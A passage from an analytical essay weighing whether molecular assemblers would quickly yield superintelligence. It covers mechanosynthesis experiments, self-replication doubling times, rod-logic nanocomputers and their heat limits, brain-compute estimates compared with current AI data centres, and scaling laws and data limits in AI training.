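| Remove a silicon atom, redesigned tool | Bare silicon | 4 K | 63 of 63 | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom, redesigned tool | Bare silicon | 77 K | 100 of 100 | Blue and colleagues |

Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem appears in these results. On bare silicon, the tool often kept its carbon and also tore a silicon atom out of the surface. On hydrogen-coated silicon, Cowie and colleagues think this happened once in 351 attempts. *Mechanosynthesis* therefore makes a good case that stickiness is a design problem rather than a law of nature, at least for carbon and hydrogen on silicon. Nobody has shown the same for diamond, or for the many other materials a general assembler would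 have to handle.

The error rates are good for chemistry but poor for manufacturing. Multiplying the four placement rates on hydrogen-coated silicon gives about a 70 per cent chance of placing all eight carbon atoms correctly on the first try. At 93 per cent per step, about one in a thousand attempts would complete a hundred steps without a mistake. Even the hundred straight successes at 77 kelvin are compatible with a true failure rate of around 3 per cent. Experimenters can inspect the site after every step, and Blue and colleagues once found and removed an unwanted silicon atom this way, but inspection and repair take time.

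The apparatus is also very far from an assembler. Chemists make the molecular tools in flasks, and each tool delivers one load and can't be used again. The microscope does one thing at a time, in a near-perfect vacuum, and cannot make any of its own parts. The transhumanist writer Michael Anissimov argued, in the comments on physicist Richard Jones's 2008 Soft Machines blog post *Coming soon (or not)*, that machines able to mass-produce solar cells and factories would pay for themselves even if they needed high vacuum and liquid helium. Jones replied that some industries use ultra-high vacuum and some use liquid helium, at great expense, but that he couldn't immediately think of one that needs both. Anissimov may be right about a mature system, but someone would first have to fund all the immature systems leading up to it.

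Working at 77 kelvin reduces the cost, because liquid nitrogen is cheap. But as Jones pointed out, cooling from room temperature to 77 kelvin only halves the shaking, according to the formula above.

All these results come from one company, which wants to sell atomically precise manufacturing, has filed patents and does not make public the data behind Blue and colleagues' paper. Another laboratory should repeat the work before anyone relies heavily on it.

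### Proteins, DNA and what AI has sped up

Engineers could also work toward an assembler by starting from the programmable molecular machines that fill cells. Drexler originally expected them to take this route, designing proteins that would build tougher machines, which would then build even tougher ones.

Chemists can already do a lot with molecules that assemble themselves in solution. They fold DNA into boxes and flasks, and one team used a DNA device to attack tumours in mice. A British group made a molecular arm that picks up a cargo molecule, swings it across and sets it down, driven by changes in the acidity of the surrounding liquid.

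AI has helped most with proteins. Working out how a single protein's chain of amino acids folds could once take months or years of laboratory work. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the fold of many proteins in minutes or hours, and newer programs propose chains that should fold into a desired shape. Work on these two problems won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

Better predictions of protein folding have removed one obstacle on Drexler's route, but others remain. Proteins are floppy, most work in water, and each step in a cell succeeds only with some probability, so cells need a great deal of machinery for repair and recycling. Engineers would still have to work out how to get from proteins to a machine that places atoms in a stiff solid.

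AI has helped less with stiff machines. Machine learning speeds up some quantum-chemical calculations and can sort microscope images, but people still have to prepare the samples and work out why experiments fail. Blue and colleagues acknowledge using an AI assistant to simulate peer reviewers' complaints.

The CBN experiments also suggest how far calculation can replace laboratory work. When the tool pulls away from the surface, the weaker of the carbon's two bonds should break. Cowie and colleagues calculated a strength of 5.200 electronvolts for its bond to the tool and 5.139 for its bond to the surface. By those figures the carbon should have stayed on the tool, but it nearly always went to the surface. A fuller simulation of the moving parts reproduced the transfer. Calculation was a better guide when Blue and colleagues wanted a tool that would keep its carbon. They replaced the germanium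 atom at the tool's centre with a carbon atom, which raised the calculated strength of its bond to the tool to 5.488 electronvolts, and in 163 attempts the new tool never released its carbon. So a faster computer would probably save some experiments, mostly those where the competing outcomes are far apart in energy.

### From one assembler to a thousand tonnes

A gram of carbon contains about 2.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> pairs of atoms. A microscope that placed one pair a minute, which is probably faster than the present procedure allows, would need about 50 million billion years to place a gram. One of Drexler's devices, at a million operations a second, would still need about 800 million years. Molecular manufacturing is therefore useful only with enormous numbers of machines, and its supporters expect to get them by having the machines copy themselves.

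If every machine builds one copy of itself in a fixed doubling time, the number of doublings needed to grow from mass *m* to mass *M* is

*n* = log<sub>2</sub>(*M* / *m*)

Growing from one gram to a thousand tonnes, a billionfold increase, takes about 30 doublings. If an assembler contained a billion carbon atoms (a figure for illustration), it would weigh about 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> grams, and a laboratory starting with just one would need about 45 doublings to reach the first gram.

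| Doubling time | One assembler to one gram | One gram to a thousand tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 2 days | 30 hours |
| One week | 10 months | 7 months |
| One year | 45 years | 30 years |

The same self-copying machine could therefore transform industry in a few days or take most of a century, depending on the doubling time. The estimate for hourly doubling also assumes that, in the last hour, the machines could take in 500 tonnes of purified raw material and get rid of the heat from processing it.

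Nobody has measured a doubling time for assemblers, so estimates are indirect. *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 essay from the research organisation Forethought, assumes advanced AI and examines how fast physical industry could then grow. In the first of its three stages, AI directs human workers, which might raise output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots run entire factories, which could copy themselves about once a year with present physical technology. The third stage is nanotechnology, for which the essay suggests that copying could eventually take a few days or weeks. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the same stages and the case for weekly doubling in *When will AI transform the physical world?*

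The yearly figure has some support from a later estimate described in Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*. That estimate uses tables of what each industry buys from the others, and also gives a doubling time of roughly a year if labour were free. Current robot production provides another check. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, about 570,000 robotic arms were made in 2025, and output doubles every eight years. Output of humanoid robots doubles every six months, but from only about 16,000. In the closest historical cases, such as mobilisation for the Second World War, growth in production sped up by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Epoch AI thinks a similar push could bring the doubling time for well-established types of robot to 10 to 16 months. Human managers and workers run these factories, so doubling in a year looks ambitious but not absurd for an industry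 that no longer needs them.

The evidence for the figure of days or weeks is much weaker. It consists of trends in how production improves with experience, and comparisons with living things. An insect that breeds in a fortnight proves that matter can copy itself that fast. But an insect makes only more insects, from food that other organisms have prepared, whereas an assembler would also have to make computers and solar cells.

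### A feasible machine without a date

In his post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that physical law allows full molecular manufacturing, but argues that this is little help in predicting how fast people will develop it. Many intermediate abilities lie between present technology and Drexler's factories, and people will probably have to work through them one at a time. Hanson compares expecting full nanotechnology to appear suddenly with expecting a helicopter to pick up a party of hikers and put them down in a distant valley. Drexler's conclusions are just as compatible with technology growing at its present rate for a few more centuries, or at a tenth of that rate for millennia.

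Hanson guessed in 2013 that the world had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way to an assembler in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, with no noticeable acceleration, and so had one to three centuries to go. Taken literally, his percentages give 63 to 243 years. Nobody knows how to measure such a percentage, and Hanson himself asked experts for better estimates. His point about the intermediate stages is stronger than his estimate, and the CBN papers fit it well because each adds an operation or two to a short list.

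Hanson says people mistakenly treat a feasible end state as an event with a date. A design that breaks no physical law shows where technology could end up, but people imagine the finished machine, notice how fast it works and conclude that it will arrive fast. In the mid-1990s, Drexler's ballpark answer for when nanotechnology would arrive was 2015, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed 2010 at the latest, but neither based his forecast on a count of the remaining steps.

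A commenter replied to Hanson that his guess of centuries might be right if only human minds did the work, but that machine intelligence could speed it up. The objection is reasonable, and it makes Hanson's guess a poor guide to a world with very capable AI. It also weakens the argument that nanotechnology would lead to superintelligence, because if people need a superior intelligence to build the assembler, the assembler can't produce the first one. Forethought's three stages likewise put AI first and nanotechnology last.

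No source here supports a date for day 0. After that day, the laboratory's single assembler has to multiply into about a gram of working machinery, roughly the scale of Drexler's sugar-cube computer. This takes about five days at Drexler's calculated doubling time of just under three hours. If each doubling instead takes Forethought's "days or weeks", read here as three days to three weeks, it takes between four and a half months and a little over two and a half years.

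## How much computing power it would provide

Bostrom claims that a nanocomputer the size of a sugar cube could match a million brains. Checking this requires three numbers: how many operations a nanocomputer performs each second, how much heat each operation produces, and how many operations per second it takes to match one brain. The first two come from Drexler's design calculations. Plausible values for the third differ by a factor of at least ten thousand.

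### Rod logic

Drexler (1991), in *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*, his MIT thesis, and a year later in *Nanosystems*, worked out a computer whose logic has no electronic parts. In *rod logic*, stiff rods about a nanometre wide slide in channels inside a solid block. A rod that has moved stands for 1 and a rod at rest stands for 0. The rods cross at right angles and carry knobs, so one rod can block another. A simple gate works like this:

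1. Two input rods cross the path of an output rod. Each input rod with the value 1 slides forward and pushes its knob into that path.
2. A clock mechanism then pulls on the output rod.
3. If neither knob is in the way, the output rod slides, which means 1. If either knob blocks it, it stays where it is, which means 0.

Engineers call this a NOR gate, and they can build any logical function from NOR gates alone. Nobody has built the molecular version, but mechanical logic works at larger sizes. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999) gives examples, including a hand-cranked machine that could play tic-tac-toe, which two people built entirely from Tinkertoys in 1975.

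Freitas also reports the figures for Drexler's benchmark processor:

| Property | Value |
|---|---|
| Logic gates | 1 million |
| Registers (one-bit memory cells) | 10,000 |
| Size | A cube about 400 nanometres on a side |
| Mass | About 10<sup>−16</sup> kg |
| Speed | About 10<sup>9</sup> operations a second |
| Power | About 60 nanowatts |

One such processor is about ten times as fast as a 1998 desktop computer. About 16 trillion of them would fit into a cubic centimetre. Together they would weigh 1.6 grams, perform 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second and give off nearly a megawatt of heat. In Drexler's design, coolant carries the heat away through branching pipes at close to the speed of sound.

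Rod logic is easier to analyse than an electronic design, but it is probably not the best computer an assembler could make. It works by moving whole atoms, which are far heavier than electrons, and Freitas estimates that electronic devices might switch a thousand to ten thousand times faster. The figures for rod logic therefore probably underestimate how fast an assembler-built computer could be, provided that the parts would behave as Drexler calculated.

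### The energy cost of erasing a bit

Physics sets a minimum for one kind of operation. According to *Landauer's limit*, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit of information produces at least

*E* = *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* ln 2

of heat, where *k*<sub>B</sub> is again Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules.

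Drexler's register uses energy when it clears a bit. It stores the bit as a ball on one side or the other of a barrier. To clear the bit, the machine lowers the barrier, so the ball can move between the two sides, and a spring then pushes the ball to one side. Because heat keeps the ball moving, the push takes work, which turns into heat.

The benchmark processor uses 60 nanowatts to perform 10<sup>9</sup> operations a second. Each operation therefore takes 6 × 10<sup>−17</sup> joules, about 21,000 times Landauer's limit, yet each gate loses only about 1.3 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per clock cycle, less than a two-hundredth of the limit. These figures are consistent because one operation involves a million gates, which together use 13 nanowatts, and the 10,000 registers use at least another 29 nanowatts if they all erase a bit in every cycle.

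The gates can go below the limit because they don't erase anything. The inputs of a NOR gate can't always be worked out from its output, so a computer that throws the inputs away loses information and must give off energy as heat. In *reversible computing*, the machine keeps the inputs until it has finished with the result. It copies the final answer, then runs its steps backwards, which restores the starting state and returns most of the energy to the springs.

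This takes extra memory and roughly twice as many steps. It also works best at low speed, because friction in such devices falls as they slow down. If the energy lost per operation is proportional to the clock rate *f*, then *N* processors produce heat *P* = *cNf*<sup>2</sup>, where *c* is a constant, and their total output is

*R* = *Nf* = √(*NP* / *c*)

Within the same limit on heat, a hundred times as many processors, each running at a tenth of the speed, would do ten times as much work. That is useful for running many minds, but each would think at a tenth of the speed.

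Estimates of the possible energy saving vary a good deal. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle suggested, according to Freitas, that nearly reversible operation could cut the energy per instruction at least a hundredfold. Earlier, Merkle (1989), in *Energy dissipation per gate operation of 10\*\*-24 joules*, pointed to a proposed superconducting device that would lose only 10<sup>−24</sup> joules per operation. The device would have to run at 4 kelvin, and even a perfect refrigerator needs about 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from that temperature to room temperature. With refrigeration included, each operation would use at least 7.5 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules, still only about a fortieth of the room-temperature limit.

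Frank (2003) projected that by mid-century reversible nanocomputers would be thousands of times more cost-effective than conventional computers of the same date for most demanding work. His figure therefore doesn't measure the improvement over today's chips.

### How many operations a brain is worth

The most careful estimate is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than thirty experts. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he measured computing power in *FLOP/s*, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a form like scientific notation.

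Carlsmith gave most weight to estimates that add up what neurons and synapses do, at whatever level of detail seems to matter for performing tasks. These suggest that between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s would be enough. A second method takes the computing power needed to imitate a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. He trusted this less, because nobody is sure how closely the imitations match those parts or how typical the parts are. Some recent models of retinal neurons would raise the figure.

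A third method applies Landauer's limit to the brain. Carlsmith discussed it with the physicist Jared Kaplan in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020). A brain uses about 20 watts at body temperature, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second. If each useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more than that many operations a second.

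Carlsmith concluded that it is more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, with a less than 10 per cent chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed. Both estimates assume that someone has the right software. He also warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. The middle estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> is reasonable to calculate with, but a conclusion that holds only at that value deserves little confidence.

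### Checking the sugar cube

A million brains at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second each would perform 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second. If each operation erased one bit, the minimum power under Landauer's limit would be about 3 watts. If each erased a thousand bits, which is more realistic for ordinary arithmetic circuits, the minimum would be about 3 kilowatts. Drexler's rod logic would dissipate 60 kilowatts. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of the brain's computing power, counting one operation of the benchmark processor as one floating-point operation.

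| Operations per second for one brain | Heat from a million brains, one bit erased per operation | The same, a thousand bits | The same, in rod logic | Volume of rod logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 0.03 W | 30 W | 600 W | 0.0006 cm³ |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 3 W | 3 kW | 60 kW | 0.06 cm³ |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 300 W | 300 kW | 6 MW | 6 cm³ |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 3 MW | 3 GW | 60 GW | 64 litres |

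At the middle estimate, the processors would fill only about 6 per cent of the cube. At 10<sup>17</sup> they would not fit, so the claim fails, and at 10<sup>21</sup> they would exceed the cube's volume by far more.

The most common mistake in this kind of estimate is to count only operations. A computer also has to remove its heat, avoid errors, store its working data and move information around. For a computer the size of a sugar cube, these are harder than fitting in enough processors.

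Sixty kilowatts is a lot of heat for a cubic centimetre, though Drexler's mug-sized sapphire block of 1986 comes close, at about 50 kilowatts per cubic centimetre. With the same flow of water per watt as that block, the sugar cube would need 12 litres a minute, about the flow of a kitchen tap, and the pipes would take up part of the cube. If the water stopped, a cube of solid diamond would reach 1,000 °C in about a tenth of a second.

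The thermal shaking that disturbs an assembler's tools also causes errors in computation. If a gate fails whenever random motion supplies an energy *B*, the chance of failure in one operation is roughly *e*<sup>−*B*/*k*<sub>B</sub>*T*</sup>. A cube that runs a million brains performs about 10<sup>27</sup> gate operations a second, so to keep failures below one a second, *B* must be at least 62 *k*<sub>B</sub>*T*, or about 2.6 × 10<sup>−19</sup> joules. To lose only 1.3 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules, a gate that stored this much energy would have to return all but one part in 20,000 of it. Nobody has measured the friction in such a gate. Designers could tolerate more failures by adding circuits that detect and correct them, or they could make the parts bigger and slower, but either would reduce the advantage.

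Memory is a tighter limit if the cube is to hold many different brains. Carlsmith mentions a simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all its synapses. He didn't have that much, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step. By the densities that Freitas gives, a cubic centimetre of nothing but fast mechanical registers would hold about 125 brains of that size, so a single brain would take up less than 1 per cent of the cube. A molecular tape would hold a thousand times more, which is still short of a million brains, and a processor has to wind through a tape to find anything.

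Signal delay is a separate obstacle to running a single brain a million times faster, which is what Bostrom wanted. A signal in a rod travels at about the speed of sound in diamond, 10,000 metres a second, and takes a microsecond to cross a centimetre. A nerve signal takes about a millisecond to cross ten centimetres of brain, so signals cross the cube only about a thousand times faster than they cross the brain. Packing the simulation into one corner of the cube would shorten the distances and might gain another factor of ten, but it would also concentrate the heat. The clock is also too slow. Synapses respond in about a millisecond, and a millionth of that is one tick of a rod-logic processor, which is only enough time for a single operation.

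With a thousandfold speed-up, an upload would experience 2.7 years each day instead of Bostrom's 2,740. Electronic signals, which Drexler assumed in 1986, or optical ones could remove most of this limit on speed. But the design Bostrom cited, a mechanical computer the size of a sugar cube, would perform enough operations for his argument but would not run an upload fast enough.

### What already exists

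When Bostrom wrote in 1998, hardware equivalent to a brain was far out of reach at the middle estimate, but today a single chip provides it. Nvidia rates its H100, an AI processor introduced in 2022, at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Its newer B300 does more than twice as many, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the B300 already brings in most of the company's AI revenue.

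Data centres use many kinds of chip, so researchers measure their combined computing power in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one H100. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest AI data centre by computing capacity. Epoch AI projected that it would have 1.1 million H100-equivalents from July 2026, down from an earlier forecast of 1.4 million. That is about 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, roughly the raw computing rate that Bostrom attributed to the sugar cube.

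| Operations per second for one brain | Brain-equivalents in one H100 | In Colossus 2 | In 1 cm³ of rod logic at full density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 100 | 110 million | 1.6 billion |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 | 1.1 million | 16 million |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 0.01 | 11,000 | 160,000 |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 0.000001 | 1.1 | 16 |

Present hardware is much less energy-efficient than rod logic would be. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the power capacity of Colossus 2's computing equipment at about 946 megawatts, so it performs about 1.2 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per joule. Rod logic would perform 1.7 × 10<sup>16</sup>, or about 14,000 times as many. Epoch's power estimates are usually accurate to within a factor of 1.4, so the ratio could reasonably be anywhere from 10,000 to 20,000.

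The gap could be even wider, because the benchmark processor is a general-purpose design that completes one operation per tick, whereas AI chips devote most of their circuits to low-precision arithmetic. A 16-bit multiplication takes a few thousand gates, so a million gates designed for this might do hundreds of operations per tick. Reversible operation might widen the gap further by Merkle's factor of a hundred. But all the figures for rod logic are calculated, whereas the H100's were measured on an existing chip.

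The cost advantage of nanocomputers is harder to estimate. Foresight Institute's *From Feynman to Nanofactories* predicts that the cost of manufactured goods will fall towards that of raw materials and energy, tens of cents per kilogram, not counting design and legal costs. If nanocomputers cost 50 cents per kilogram, a dollar would buy about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations a second. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) gives Epoch's cost estimate for New Carlisle as $35 billion. It had some 690,000 H100-equivalents at the time, so each cost about $51,000, which works out to 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations a second per dollar. The ratio is 10<sup>15</sup>, but it is meaningless in practice because the owner of a nearly free computer would still have to pay for electricity.

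A fairer comparison includes electricity. Assuming the New Carlisle equipment lasts five years and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a brain-equivalent at the middle estimate costs around $11,000 a year, mostly for hardware. A rod-logic version would draw 0.06 watts and cost about 4 cents a year. Nanocomputers would then be roughly 250,000 times cheaper to own and run, excluding design and cooling. Foresight Institute expects computers "thousands of times more powerful and simultaneously thousands of times cheaper", which would mean at least a million times more computing power per dollar if the two factors multiply.

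Gains this large would be hard to achieve through ordinary growth. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a 14,000-fold increase would take about eight years. But with today's chips, a site with 14,000 times the capacity of Colossus 2 would need 13 terawatts, nearly four times the world's average electricity output. A nanocomputer would do the same work on the power that Colossus 2 uses now.

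Even so, these gains would add to computing power that is already plentiful. According to The Decoder, the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, which is 15 million brain-equivalents at the middle estimate. If a shortage of computing power were the only obstacle to superintelligence, a well-funded laboratory could have built one by now without an assembler. The nanotechnology argument originally needed the assembler to take computing power from too little to more than enough. On middle estimates, the assembler would now multiply a supply that could already run many such minds, if anyone knew how to program them.

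One could still argue that nanotechnology would provide the first sufficient hardware. If a brain needs 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, all of Colossus 2 could match only one brain, though Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that a brain needs more than this. Memory gives a better argument. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, and at the same ratio of memory to computing power, Colossus 2 would have about 88,000 terabytes. That is enough for only nine brains of the size Izhikevich described, even if the computing power were enough for a million. This shortage of memory matters a great deal for copying brains, but perhaps very little for a trained system that stores its knowledge more compactly. Training a system also takes far more computation than running it, so hardware that could run a mind might be too small to produce one.

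No source supports an estimate of how long the laboratory with an assembler would take to design and debug the first nanocomputer. If a tested design were ready on day 0, the laboratory could make a gram of nanocomputers about one doubling time after it had a gram of working machinery. The doubling time is under three hours on Drexler's figures and three days to three weeks on Forethought's. The gram of nanocomputers would supply about 10 million brain-equivalents at the middle estimate, nine times as many as Colossus 2, if the laboratory could remove 600 kilowatts of heat from it.

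## Turning computing power into superior intelligence by training and search

At the middle estimate, a gram of nanocomputers would match the computing power of about ten million brains, but it would have no intelligent software to run. In 1998, Bostrom guessed that learning methods or simulated evolution would produce that software within a few years. Nobody can test this on nanocomputers yet, but computing power has grown enormously since he wrote, and developers have used it to train AI systems, so his guess can now be compared with their results.

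### Very fast insects

Alexander Chislenko, who commented on Vinge's essay in the same collection as Bostrom, doubted that hardware would be enough. If people could already model a small insect's intelligence, he wrote, and forty years later had a million times the memory and speed, they would have "a lot of very fast insects". Anything better would require better design methods, which slow humans would have to invent or computers would have to evolve. He thought simulated evolution had great promise but would often be held back by slow test cycles, as with a spaceship's control system, or by the need for safety, as with a nuclear power station's.

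Murphy's Counterpoint, Vinge's logarithmic rule, is a different objection, because it lets better hardware keep improving software, though only slowly.

Bostrom could accept much of this and still be right about the timing if people found a good learning method soon after they had the hardware. He and Chislenko disagree about how hard such methods are to find. In the extreme case, computers would be so fast that a crude search would be enough, even without a good learning method.

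### The cost of re-running evolution

Evolution produced human minds without understanding them, so a computer that repeated its search might do the same. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated the computing power this would take:

1. About 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly (100,000), that makes 10<sup>24</sup> neurons. Other animals might raise the total to 10<sup>25</sup>.
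2. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. To get through a billion years in one year, the simulation has to run a billion times faster than life.
3. Simulating one neuron in real time takes anywhere from about 1 FLOP/s, for models that lump neurons together, to about 10<sup>10</sup>, for very detailed ones.

Multiplying these gives 10<sup>34</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP/s. Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup>, so their lower end is a thousandth of the product of their own components. Even 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP/s is about nine billion times the computing rate of Colossus 2.

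Rod logic would not close the gap by itself:

| FLOP/s required | Mass of rod logic | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>31</sup> | 1,000 tonnes | 600 terawatts, about 170 times the world's electricity output |
| 10<sup>34</sup> | 1 million tonnes | More than three times the sunlight that reaches the Earth |
| 10<sup>44</sup> | 10<sup>16</sup> tonnes | About 16 times the output of the Sun |

Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste. They have electric power, so they need not reinvent the chemistry of cells. They could select for intelligence directly, whereas much of evolution was driven by other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. They could also avoid producing mutations that are always fatal. Shulman and Bostrom say that such savings might amount to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that they have no good basis for choosing among these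 figures.

The brute-force argument therefore depends on the size of the savings, which nobody knows. If the savings were 25 orders of magnitude, the low estimate would fall to a million operations a second, and people would have had enough hardware decades ago. If they were 5 orders of magnitude, the estimate would fall to 10<sup>26</sup> operations a second. Present chips would need about 86 terawatts for that, but ten kilograms of rod logic would need only 6 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. So an assembler would make brute force practical for only a narrow part of the range of possible savings.

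All of this assumes that one Earth's worth of evolution is enough. Shulman and Bostrom warn that human existence is poor evidence for that assumption. Even if intelligence were so hard to evolve that only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life produced it, the inhabitants of such a planet would still see that evolution had succeeded there. In that case, someone who simulated a single Earth would almost certainly fail to produce intelligence.

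How seriously to take this depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers in some suitable class. Every evolved observer sees that evolution succeeded, whether it was easy or hard, so they can't infer the difficulty from its success. The *Self-Indication Assumption* adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. This favours easy evolution so strongly that almost no evidence could outweigh it. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence.

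Other animals provide better evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants have since developed learning, memory and tool use on separate branches. Humans would exist whether or not these animals had developed those abilities, so the fact that they did suggests that those steps are not very hard. But all these animals inherited a nervous system from the same ancestor, and none reached human-level intelligence.

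Trained AI avoids the problem, because nobody's existence depends on whether an artificial neural network learns. Its search also takes much less computation than evolution's. Evolution makes random changes and keeps what survives, whereas a training program calculates how to adjust each connection in the network to reduce its errors, and adjusts them all together. Colossus 2 could perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations in a year, while the low estimate for evolution is 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>. If a training run of a year or less on that machine ever produces a superior intelligence, it will have used at least about ten orders of magnitude fewer operations than evolution did.

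### What scaling laws predict

Trained systems improve in a fairly regular way as they grow. A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that describes this. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from one that an earlier team led by Jordan Hoffmann published in 2022:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*<sup>*α*</sup> + *B* / *D*<sup>*β*</sup>

*L* measures how badly a language model predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. *E* is the error that would remain no matter how large the model and its data became. The other letters are constants.

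Computing power affects the formula indirectly, through *N* and *D*. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so more computing power lets a developer increase both. Hoffmann's team found that the two should grow in equal proportion, so each should grow with the square root of computing power. With a million times the computing power, a developer should train a model a thousand times larger on a thousand times as much data. A developer who had been using 10 trillion tokens would need 10 quadrillion.

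An assembler could make the computers but not the training text. Suppose, for illustration, that both exponents are 0.3 and that model size and data contribute equally to the removable error at the start. If *N* and *D* each grow a thousandfold, 87 per cent of the removable error disappears. If the model grows a millionfold and the data stays the same, which takes the same amount of computation, only 49 per cent disappears, because the part due to model size almost vanishes but the part due to limited data doesn't change.

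Language models' test scores follow a pattern much like Murphy's Counterpoint, Vinge's rule. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It found that ten times the training computation adds 0.79 to the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Performance measured this way rises with the logarithm of computing power.

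Logarithmic growth can still produce large gains. A millionfold increase adds six times 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 114. A model that scored 20 per cent would then score 97 per cent, and one that scored 1 per cent would score 54 per cent. This assumes the trend holds over the whole range. Scores on a test that people wrote are also weak evidence of abilities beyond those of the most capable humans.

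Developers now train very large networks whose inner workings nobody wrote. This is close to the unpredictable, biological style of engineering that Vinge took as a sign of the singularity, so both that sign and his logarithmic rule have appeared.

### Making up for a shortage of data

Developers have three ways to use computing power when they run short of human text, and each one weakens the square-root argument.

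**Reinforcement learning** trains a system by trial and error on tasks whose results a program can check, such as solving mathematics problems or writing code. The system produces its own experience, so faster hardware yields more of it. But people still have to supply the tasks and the checks. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for skills like using a web browser or a spreadsheet. He argues this would make little sense if developers were close to a system that learns as people do. Chislenko's point about slow tests also applies. A nanocomputer could run simulated tasks much faster, but a robot would still have to wait for physical events to happen. Shulman and Bostrom thought evolving minds in full-sized robot bodies might take millions of years.

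**Synthetic data** is training material that another AI system has written or reworked. *Distillation*, a related method, trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with about 3 per cent of the training computation. But distillation requires a teacher, and the first superior intelligence will not have a superior one to learn from. Developers might do better by generating many attempts at a problem and keeping only those that pass a check, but this again depends on good checks.

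**Inference computing** is the computation that a trained model uses when it answers. Models that reason at length before answering use more of it and often do better. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models helped about as much as a tenfold increase in training computation, though each answer cost much more. Nanocomputers would help most directly with inference, because a model that has learned to reason needs no new data to reason for longer.

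Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) searches for strong bottlenecks and concludes that data shortages would slow very rapid AI progress but not stop it from accelerating. That may be right, but even a slowdown would lengthen the wait after day 0, and the assembler doesn't supply the missing data.

### Dividing the credit

If better hardware produced most of the progress in AI, a sudden jump in hardware should produce much more progress. Researchers have tried to measure hardware's share, and their estimates depend heavily on the method.

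In some older fields of computing, researchers can compare the effects of software and hardware by running new programs on old computers and old programs on new ones. Ho and colleagues describe such an experiment with SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a complicated logical statement true. Solvers from 2019 running on 1999 computers solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on 2019 computers, so twenty years of better software had helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware.

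Ho and colleagues used statistics because they couldn't rerun the history of language models like this. They collected the published results of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token became more effective every year. They found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over the whole period, this is a reduction by a factor of about 22,000. Even so, they concluded that growth in computing power had improved performance more than growth in efficiency had.

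Gundlach and colleagues showed that most of the figure of 22,000 probably doesn't come from ideas that would work on any computer. They trained small models, removed known improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computation the models then needed. Together, all the improvements they tested reduced the computation needed at small scale by less than a factor of ten.

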